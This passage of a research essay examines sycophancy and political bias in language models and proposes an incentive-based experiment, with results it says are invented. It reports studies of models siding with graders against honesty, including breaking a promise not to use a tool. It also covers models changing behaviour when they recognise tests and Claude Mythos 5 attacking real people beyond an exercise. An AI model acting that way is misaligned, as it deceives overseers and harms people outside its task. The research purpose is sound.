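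In the theory behind the method, Mytsyk and colleagues assume that a model has an honest component, which gives the answer the model's own knowledge suggests, and a sycophantic one, which repeats the user's view regardless. Suppose the model answers "true" in 90% of attempts when asked neutrally, and a user then suggests "false". If the sycophantic component produces 20% of the attempts, the model answers "true" in 0.8 × 90% = 72% of all attempts. Successful training would eliminate the sycophantic attempts and bring the rate back to 90%.

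Transcripts in which the model reasons its way to one conclusion and then gives the opposite answer are offered as evidence that it has a separate honest answer. But a user's opinion might also change the model's reasoning, or the model might treat the opinion as evidence. In those cases there may be no separate honest answer to recover. The proof that honest answers receive more reward than sycophantic ones assumes that the model has an honest answer, so it cannot be evidence for one. The proof also compares expected rewards in large groups and does not show that training will reduce sycophancy.

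To find out what produced the effect, the researchers trained the same model with parts of the truth serum and with related scoring rules. The table shows the percentage-point change after each kind of training.

| Training reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
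| Correct answers, using the key | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Randomized robust truth serum | 0 | −5 |

With the information score alone, which rewards answers that are more common than predicted, the model gave the same answer to almost everything. The prediction score was needed to keep its forecasts realistic. The prediction score also worked fairly well by itself, which is surprising because it does not depend on which answer the model gives. Mytsyk and colleagues cannot explain this, but they suggest that the prompt's description of the reward may have discouraged the model from agreeing with the user, or that attempts with the majority answer also tended to contain better predictions.

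The Peer Truth Serum uses no predictions. It rewards an answer for matching another attempt, and rewards it more if the answer has been rare in the past. The two robust versions have stronger guarantees that honesty is the best policy in small groups, but they reward agreement with no extra reward for rarity, and neither reduced sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers causes the reduction. The evidence is weak because the robust versions also score each attempt against far fewer others, and the added noise alone could have made them fail. The prediction score also worked on its own, which doesn't fit the conjecture well.

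Simpler training did at least as well as the truth serum. Fine-tuning the model on examples that paired users' opinions with correct answers cut the share of changed answers to 1%, with about one-eightieth of the computation. We would expect so little computation to remove the bias on questions outside the training set if the model already knew the answers. Another method adjusted only 32 small components of the model and cut the share to 3% on new questions. But when the prompt was worded differently, the adjusted model's accuracy fell by 12 points with the user's opinion and 15 points without it.

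The truth serum had less effect on other models. In the true-or-false test, three of the five models behaved much as before, although one of them, Qwen3-4B, was already changing only 10% of its answers. All five held their positions longer on average when a user kept pushing back over several turns, and the improvement was statistically significant for three. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so some differences between models and rewards may be due to chance.

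### Does a reward for truth remove a political lean?

An older experiment suggests that rewarding truth on ordinary questions need not make a model politically neutral. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which are trained to supply the scores in some kinds of reinforcement learning. They trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, including scientific and everyday facts, and removed the few political examples they found. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with both statements in a pair on the same topic.

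The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge size and training set, and the gap usually grew with judge size. It was widest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions, and it reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Style could explain the pattern if false statements and right-leaning ones share certain words, but a simple model given only short sequences of words clearly reproduced it for just one of the four training sets.

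The experiment doesn't show that training on truth caused the left lean. Fulay and colleagues left open whether training on truth produces more political bias than other kinds of training, and judges trained on human preferences also leaned left. Many political statements are also value judgements, which scientific facts alone can't settle. A judge trained to score claims about photosynthesis must extrapolate when it scores a claim about the minimum wage, and it may rely on associations from its pretraining text.

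The judges were small and are now dated. Damani and colleagues instead scored answers by matching them against a key, which avoids any slant from a learned judge. Their method still requires extrapolating to questions without a key, so rewarding correct answers about unemployment may leave a model's opinions about unions unchanged or shift them in an unexpected direction.

### Learning what the grader wants

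A model can also earn a training reward by predicting which answer the grader will accept, whether or not it believes that answer. People paid for correct answers about political rumours can do the same.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had not included safety training, and further trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's the preferences were reversed. The researchers did not put this information in the prompt, partly because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted.

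In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for a coding task. A checkpoint from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, showed a similar trend. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or leadership, but their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The trend was weaker on some coding tasks than on others.

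These tests covered coding style and honesty about a task, so extending the result to factual questions is an inference. If it does extend, a reward for correct answers may elicit the model's prediction of the answer key. For the official unemployment rate, that prediction will usually match the model's belief, because a model that can predict the key has the relevant information. For a disputed claim, a model might give the answer it expects the graders to hold, much as it might give a user the answer it expects the user to like.

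In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that perfect feedback cannot rule out this outcome. They call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most likely, and truthful if it is correct. Rewarding true answers does make honesty the best policy, as long as the evaluator is right. For example, if a football referee is rewarded whenever an infallible video review confirms his offside call, he does best by saying what he thinks is most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong.

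Rewarding correct answers doesn't show what a model has learned to report if the evaluator makes mistakes outside the training data. Suppose an engineer correctly labels a set of programs as working or broken, and a model learns to predict the labels. It may have learned to report whether the code works or what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full reward in training, but they give different answers about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a model that reports what the engineer would say an evaluation simulator.

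Their main theorem has two central conditions:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in at least one situation outside it.
- The training method is indifferent between all models that perform optimally in the training situations.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model, because both receive the same reward. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a model can learn, every fully capable model becomes an evaluation simulator, since predicting the mistakes gets more reward than answering honestly. Random mistakes need not have this effect.

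The framework also assumes that the model and its developers represent the world with the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one of them. The developers can base feedback only on what they can observe, and they cannot observe the model's beliefs.

The main theorem shows that a dishonest model is possible, but not how likely one is. Real training methods may favour some successful models over others. Friedl and colleagues suggest using evidence from a model's internal activity as feedback, which their result does not cover. The theorem also does not imply that rewarding correct answers about checkable facts will produce false answers, because an evaluation simulator answers correctly wherever the evaluator is right.

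The result limits what researchers can learn by testing a trained model on new questions. If a slant also disappears on questions that were never rewarded, the model has not simply memorised an answer key. But an honest model and an evaluation simulator will both pass that test if a grader would have marked the new questions correctly. Researchers can tell the two apart only by using questions that the grader would get wrong and on which the model has better information.

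## How should the test be run on a model, and what would a persisting bias show?

The design below is a proposal for the missing experiment, which would combine an accuracy incentive, a directional cue and checkable political facts. All the results are invented to illustrate the calculation.

### Questions, cues and payoffs

The main set contains 200 statements about politics that can be checked against official records, and the model gives the percentage chance that each is true. The true answer favors the left for half of them, as with the budget deficit under Clinton, and the right for the other half, as with unemployment under Reagan. Leading models will know these famous figures, so most statements should concern more obscure ones, such as those for a single state or quarter. On each side, half of the statements should be true and half false, because otherwise a model that tends to agree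 with whatever it reads could look politically biased. The researcher then converts each percentage into the probability the model gave to the answer that favors the left.

Three smaller sets serve as checks:

- Non-political placebo statements have the same form, for example that one city had more rain than another in a given year. A party label should not affect them.
- Pressured placebo statements come with a wrong suggestion from the user. They give the model a reason to misreport that has nothing to do with politics.
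- Unresolved statements concern figures that nobody has published yet, such as next quarter's unemployment rate. The model can't have memorised the answer or learned what an answer key contains.

The directional cue is one sentence from the user, either "I'm a progressive Democrat" or "I'm a conservative Republican". A third condition has no cue. The cue contains no opinion that could count as evidence, and it doesn't assign the model a persona.

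Every statement appears with each cue under seven incentives:

1. No incentive.
2. A flat score of 15 points, whatever the answer.
3. An accuracy appeal.
4. A quadratic score of up to 1 point.
5. The same score, up to 3 points.
6. The same score, up to 15 points.
7. The 15-point score, with 12 points for "I don't know".

The flat score resembles the flat fee that control groups received in some human experiments. It introduces points and implies that someone is counting them, but doesn't reward accuracy. Comparing it with the 15-point quadratic score separates the effect of rewarding accuracy from the effect of mentioning points.

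Under the quadratic score, the model earns the maximum multiplied by one minus its squared error. If it believes a statement with probability p and reports p, its expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) of the maximum. Answering "I don't know" earns 12 of 15 points, or 0.8 of the maximum, so it gives a higher expected score when p(1 − p) is greater than 0.2, which means when p is between about 28% and 72%.

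Three cues and seven incentives make 21 prompts for each statement. Running each prompt ten times on 200 statements takes 42,000 short conversations, not counting the smaller sets. The prompts should use several wordings of each incentive, because paraphrases of a single scoring rule have produced quite different behaviour.

### Fresh conversations and equal time to think

Each answer should come from a new conversation. Stating a belief can influence what a person does next, and Yamin and colleagues avoid this effect in models by asking for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations. Separate conversations also let researchers test one model on every statement under every cue and payoff, with no memory of the other trials, whereas survey researchers mostly have to compare different people.

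Before the main experiment, the researcher asks the model about every statement several times with no cue or incentive, in different wordings and in both positive and negative form. This knowledge check sorts the statements into those the model reliably gets right, those it reliably gets wrong, and those where it is unsure or inconsistent. Models may assume that an unidentified asker leans left, which makes the check an imperfect baseline, so the main comparison is between the left and right cues.

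A promised score may also make the model reason for longer, and longer reasoning alone can change its answers. Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases that determined the correct probability of an outcome. They asked for that probability and, in a separate prompt, for a decision under stated costs. This let them separate losses caused by wrong probabilities from losses caused by decisions that did not fit the probabilities the model had reported.

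On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made the best decision at all nine cost settings, while GPT-5.5 without reasoning often made choices that did not fit its own probabilities. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, the version without reasoning made the choice that fit it only 87% to 90% of the time. Reasoning can therefore change both what a model concludes about the facts and how well it applies a payoff.

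To separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of longer reasoning, the researcher should use one reasoning setting throughout and record how much the model writes before answering. If it writes more under the 15-point score, the researcher should add a flat-score group in which the model is told to reason at similar length. If the gap shrinks as much in that group as it does under the 15-point score, the longer reasoning caused the change.

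### Checking that the payoff works

Multiplying every payoff by 15 does not change which report earns the most. A model with no other motive will give the same honest answer for 1 point as for 15, so an unchanged answer does not show that it ignored the score. Stakes matter only when something competes with accuracy, as in the pressured placebo statements. If the model has learned that a river is 900 km long but agrees with a user who says 600 km, a higher stake should make it agree less often.

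Changing the reward for "I don't know" provides another check, even for a model with no competing motive. Raising the reward from 12 to 13.5 points should make the model decline to answer whenever its probability is between about 11% and 89%, instead of between 28% and 72%.

Moon measures responsiveness to a threshold by taking how much the model's behavior changes in cases where the rule calls for a different decision and subtracting how much it changes in cases where the rule does not. For example, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should make a model withhold an answer that it is told has a 70% chance of being right, but not one with a 95% chance. If it withholds both, it has become more cautious in general without following the rule.

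### A worked estimate with invented numbers

The table shows invented averages for the 200 political statements. Each figure is the probability the model gives to the answer that flatters the left, and the gap is the left-cue figure minus the right-cue figure.

| Incentive | Left cue | No cue | Right cue | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 53% | 36% | 30 |
| Flat 15 points | 65% | 53% | 37% | 28 |
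| Accuracy appeal | 63% | 52% | 39% | 24 |
| Score up to 1 point | 61% | 52% | 41% | 20 |
| Score up to 3 points | 59% | 52% | 43% | 16 |
| Score up to 15 points | 58% | 52% | 45% | 13 |

The main estimate is a difference-in-differences, the gap without the accuracy incentive minus the gap with it:

(65 − 37) − (58 − 45) = 28 − 13 = 15 points.

This subtraction removes any effect the score has equally under both cues. If mentioning points made every answer 5 points more favourable to the left, the estimate would not change. The flat score is a better baseline than no incentive, because a comparison with no incentive would show a fall of 17 points, 2 of which came from merely mentioning points.

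A general drift towards 50% would also shrink the gap, and the subtraction does not remove this effect. The ordinary placebo statements show how large the drift is. Suppose the model's average report on true placebo statements it knows falls from 90% under the flat score to 88% under the 15-point score. Its distance from 50% then falls by 5%, from 40 points to 38. The same drift would reduce a gap of 28 points by 1.4 points, leaving 13.6 of the 15 points to explain.

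The stakes allow a further calculation. In the earlier model of a respondent who enjoys giving the congenial answer, the bias in a report is inversely proportional to the weight on accuracy. Suppose the language model already gives accuracy some weight, equal to what a 1-point score would add. With a stake of k points, the gap should then be

G + B/(1 + k),

where G is the part that no stake would remove and B is the part due to misreporting under the flat score. The flat score (k = 0) gives G + B = 28 and the 1-point score gives G + B/2 = 20, so B = 16 and G = 12. The formula then predicts gaps of 16 at 3 points and 13 at 15 points, as in the table. In a real experiment, the researcher would have to estimate the model's existing weight on accuracy as well, and the fit would be much rougher.

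The margin of error depends mainly on the number of statements. If the fall in the gap has a standard deviation of 40 points across the 200 statements, the standard error is 40/√200, or 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 21 points. Running each prompt 100 times instead of 10 would not narrow the interval much, because it would only measure the same 200 statements more precisely.

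### What would each result mean?

In the invented results, the gap shrinks steadily as the stake rises. If the model also passes the manipulation check, at least part of the bias was in its reports. The knowledge check can strengthen this conclusion if, on statements the model reliably gets right when asked neutrally, the score moves its answers under both cues back towards the truth. If the gap shrinks but the answers become no more accurate, the model may only have made its errors more balanced. The conclusion also depends on matching the reasoning length, because an incentive can change how a respondent works out an honest answer, as with congenial inference in people.

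If a bias persists under a payoff that changes the model's other answers, the leading explanation is a stored belief. In people, uncertainty or a strong desire to cheer for their side could also explain it, but here the model reports probabilities at several stakes, which makes both explanations less likely. A model that reports 0% or 100% at every stake may still prefer the biased answer too strongly for these stakes to change its report.

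In the human experiments, Democrats and Republicans are different people and can hold different beliefs, but here the left-cue and right-cue answers come from the same model, so a stored belief should show up under every cue. Suppose that on 30 statements about crime, the model gives the left-flattering answer a probability of about 70% whoever is asking and whatever the stake, although that answer is correct only half the time. This constant slant is the best candidate for a biased belief.

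If the model's answers differ by the user's party at every stake, that difference is a weaker candidate for a held belief. The model may be using the user's party to interpret the question, or it may draw on different information depending on who is asking. What people usually call a belief about unemployment does not depend on the user's party.

If the payoff changes neither the political answers nor the pressured placebo answers, and a higher reward for "I don't know" has no effect either, the experiment is uninformative. The bias could be a belief, a habit or an attempt to please. Reporting it as "bias resistant to incentives" would be a mistake, because there is no evidence that the payoff influenced how the model chose its answers. The researcher can try clearer wording, more reasoning or a more capable model.

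Some biased answers may turn into "I don't know" when that reply earns points, which suggests that the model gave them because it didn't know the answer. Suppose the model declines 40% of the statements. Under the 15-point score without that option, the gap was 28 points on those statements and 3 points on the rest, which gives an overall gap of 0.4 × 28 + 0.6 × 3 = 13 points. The declined statements therefore account for 11.2 of the 13 points of bias that remained at the highest stake.

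To support that interpretation, the knowledge check should show that the model was unsure about the statements it declined. If it knew most of them, it may have been avoiding politics rather than admitting ignorance. Placebo statements of equal difficulty can reveal such avoidance, because a model that declines 40% of the political statements but 10% of the matched placebos has a reason other than uncertainty. Averaging the "I don't know" replies into the gap as answers of 50% would hide whether the model was unsure or avoiding politics.

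The gap could also reverse, so that the model gives progressives more answers that flatter the right than it gives conservatives once it is told about the score. Honest reporting can remove a gap caused by misreporting, but it gives no reason for the gap to reverse. The model may have taken the wording as a hint that the user's side is wrong, or that the asker wants it to show independence. A milder possibility is that it overcorrected, as Prior and colleagues suspected some of their human respondents did. If the reversal appears with only one wording of the incentive, a misread hint is the more likely cause.

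### Does asking for accuracy bring out a different character?

One objection is that the incentive changes which character the model plays, rather than making it report its belief. A model told to "answer as accurately as possible" may respond like an exam candidate, while the same model without that phrase responds like a friendly assistant. On this view, the exam candidate's answers are no more the model's own than the assistant's.

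Using several stakes partly answers the objection. A change of character should happen as soon as the prompt mentions accuracy or marks, and promising 15 points instead of 1 should add little. A drop in the gap from 28 to 13 with the 1-point score, and no further change at higher stakes, would fit the objection well. A gradual fall to 20, 16 and 13 would better fit a trade-off between accuracy and something else. The evidence would not be decisive, because a larger number of points could also make the exam seem more serious.

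The unresolved statements also help show whether the score only makes the model switch to an exam style, in which it recites reference works. Reference works contain an answer about unemployment in 1988, but not about unemployment next quarter. If the score shrinks the gap by similar amounts on resolved and unresolved statements, the model is probably not just switching styles.

Even then, the experiment could show only which answers the model gives when accuracy counts for more, not which character's beliefs are the model's real ones. Knowing those answers may be enough for someone who wants to rely on them.

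### Does the score give away the test?

Promising a model points for factual accuracy makes it fairly obvious that it is being tested, and recent models often suspect this even without such a clue. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so a factual quiz might arouse less of this suspicion. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

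Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best of nine leading models ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time, and 95% for transcripts of a model working as an agent.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and there is less evidence about whether its behaviour changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit that looked for this awareness in Mythos 5.2's internal activity. The reviewing system connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour,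 or in which direction.

A model's belief about what a test measures may matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests of agents with similar decisions in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true objective or a false one changed its success rate considerably, in opposite directions.

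An informal experiment seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task that tempted models to take an illegitimate shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 53%, down from 57%. peralice calls the work very tentative. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the line announces a test and hints at its objective.

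A model being tested for political bias might infer that the test is about whether it panders to Republicans, and stop pandering for that reason. If it makes this inference equally often in every condition, the experiment will underestimate the bias in ordinary use, but the comparison between incentives can still be informative. If it makes the inference more often when the prompt mentions a score, the estimated effect of the payoff will include the effect of the inference.

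The researcher can reduce the problem by stating in every prompt, in identical words, that it is a test. Some flat-score prompts should also name an objective, either factual accuracy or something irrelevant such as clear writing. If naming accuracy shrinks the gap as much as offering 15 points does, the payoff has added nothing. In separate conversations, the researcher can ask the model what each prompt measures, much as Törnberg and Schimmel asked who was asking.

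Checking the model's replies for signs that it suspects a test is useful but not enough, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which acknowledges this limit, compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real use. A higher rate in evaluations would suggest that the evaluations look artificial. A comparison with real conversations in which users happen to reveal their politics and then ask a factual question would show whether the unpaid gap exists outside the experiment.

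### Is there one belief to reveal?

Incentives can reveal a belief only if the model has one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat it as an open question whether language models have beliefs. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict text cannot have them, because tracking the truth could help it predict text well. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans still came to track the truth about many things.

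Herrmann and Levinstein also reject bets and scoring rules as ways of measuring a model's beliefs, because a model can't receive the payment and may not care about money. They propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Their objection is a good reason to check, as the proposed experiment does, that a stated score changes the model's answers. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal much, which was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when models carry out long tasks as agents.

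They set four requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation should be mostly right on subjects the model ought to know. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a starting point for interpretation and don't require accuracy on everything. They compare it to working out an unknown language by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, while leaving open what they think about monetary policy. The placebo statements and the knowledge check serve the same purpose in the experiment.

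But accuracy alone can't identify a belief. On settled facts, "true" usually coincides with "accepted by scientists" and "easy to verify online", so an accurate method could be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein showed how easily this happens with a probe that had identified true statements more than 80% of the time. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%.

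Coherence requires a model's beliefs to fit together and to stay the same when statements are reworded. If a model gives a 70% chance that unemployment rose and a 60% chance that it fell or stayed the same, the total is 130%, so no single belief matches both reports. The method should also handle combinations of statements. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers, which makes the test especially useful for the unresolved statements. Coherence is not sufficient either, because a consistent account of what most people think would also pass.

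Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across subjects. A measure that works on rainfall but fails on budget deficits is not uniform. The payoff should meet a similar standard before a researcher trusts it on political statements, so the manipulation check uses different subjects.

A model uses a representation when the representation guides what the model does. Yamin and colleagues turned this into two tests of a model's reported probabilities and applied them to medical diagnosis. First, the model should become more likely to choose actions that suit a positive diagnosis as its reported probability of that diagnosis rises. Second, once the report is known, the model's action should give no further information about the true diagnosis. If it does, the model used information that its report left out.

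In an invented example of the second test applied to political facts, a model reports a 60% chance that each of 100 statements is true. In separate conversations, it decides whether to rely on each statement in a budget plan, and it relies on 50. If 40 of those 50 are true, but only 20 of the 50 it rejected are, its decisions reflected information missing from its reports. Yamin and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in medical diagnosis, but it was fairly small for the strongest models. Passing the test does not prove honesty, because a model that reports and acts at random would also pass.

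The same comparison can show how much a party cue affects a model. Suppose a model tells a conservative user that unemployment probably rose under a Democratic president. If it then uses the correct, lower figure when the same user asks for a budget plan, the bias was probably only in the stated answer. If it uses the wrong figure in the plan too, the cue has affected more than the model's wording.

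A model's reports can also conflict with its actions when no user is pushing for an answer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated a cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In simulated repetitions, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its answer evidently did not control its action. One could say that it believed the answer and disregarded it, or that it had no single belief behind both the answer and the action.

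If a model's answers are incoherent, change with the subject and do not guide its actions, a bias that survives an incentive cannot reveal a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be useful to describe a model as having beliefs if none of its representations met their requirements. The bias might still matter to anyone who relies on the model's answers.

### An inherited error or a motivated belief?

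A model that passes every check and still holds a slanted belief about crime may have learned it from text in which the error was common. A person who had read only one side's newspapers could make the same mistake without wanting to help that side. Yamin and colleagues distinguish inaccurate beliefs held in good faith from probabilities that a model states but does not act on, which its training may have distorted. A good enough incentive can expose the distorted report, but it can't correct the good-faith error, because a promise of points gives the model no information about crime.

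Asking whether the belief was reasonable given the text doesn't help either. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that developers control a model's evidence and could in principle give it terrible beliefs without any fault in its reasoning. Judging which false beliefs a model should have formed from an enormous collection of text is also much harder than checking whether they are false.

A belief is motivated if the model forms or keeps it because of the conclusion it favours, and would have judged the same evidence differently had it favoured the other side. A persisting bias alone doesn't show this. To call it motivated, researchers would need evidence of the following kinds:

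- The error changes sides when the beneficiary does. The researcher gives the model a table about a fictional policy and varies only which party introduced it. The table should settle the answer, as in Sun and colleagues' problems, so that an honest prior opinion about the parties has no bearing on it.
- The model treats unwelcome evidence more strictly. If it can request more rows of data before answering, it stops early when the results suit one side and keeps looking when they don't.
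- The error depends on what the answer is useful for. It appears when a conclusion pleases the user or lets the model finish a task, and disappears when nothing depends on the conclusion.
- Training rewarded the conclusion. Researchers can look for this in published checkpoints, such as those that Moon tested. A slant that is already present after pretraining probably came from the text. One that first appears when the model learns from human preferences is more suspicious, though the raters may have honestly held the same mistaken view.

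The incentive experiment should accompany the first three tests, to confirm that the error persists when the model is rewarded for accuracy. Otherwise, the model might just be telling people on each side what they want to hear.

Järviniemi and colleagues found something close to motivated reasoning in Mythos 5. The model often concluded that the people it was attacking were simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable, and its justifications were invalid. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. But a model might also give bad reasons for this convenient conclusion because it honestly expects everything in an evaluation to be simulated. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could present the same evidence to a model that has no attack to carry out, and to one whose task would be easier if the people were real. If the model calls the people simulated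 only when that helps it, the belief is motivated. If it does so in every case, an inherited assumption is the better explanation.
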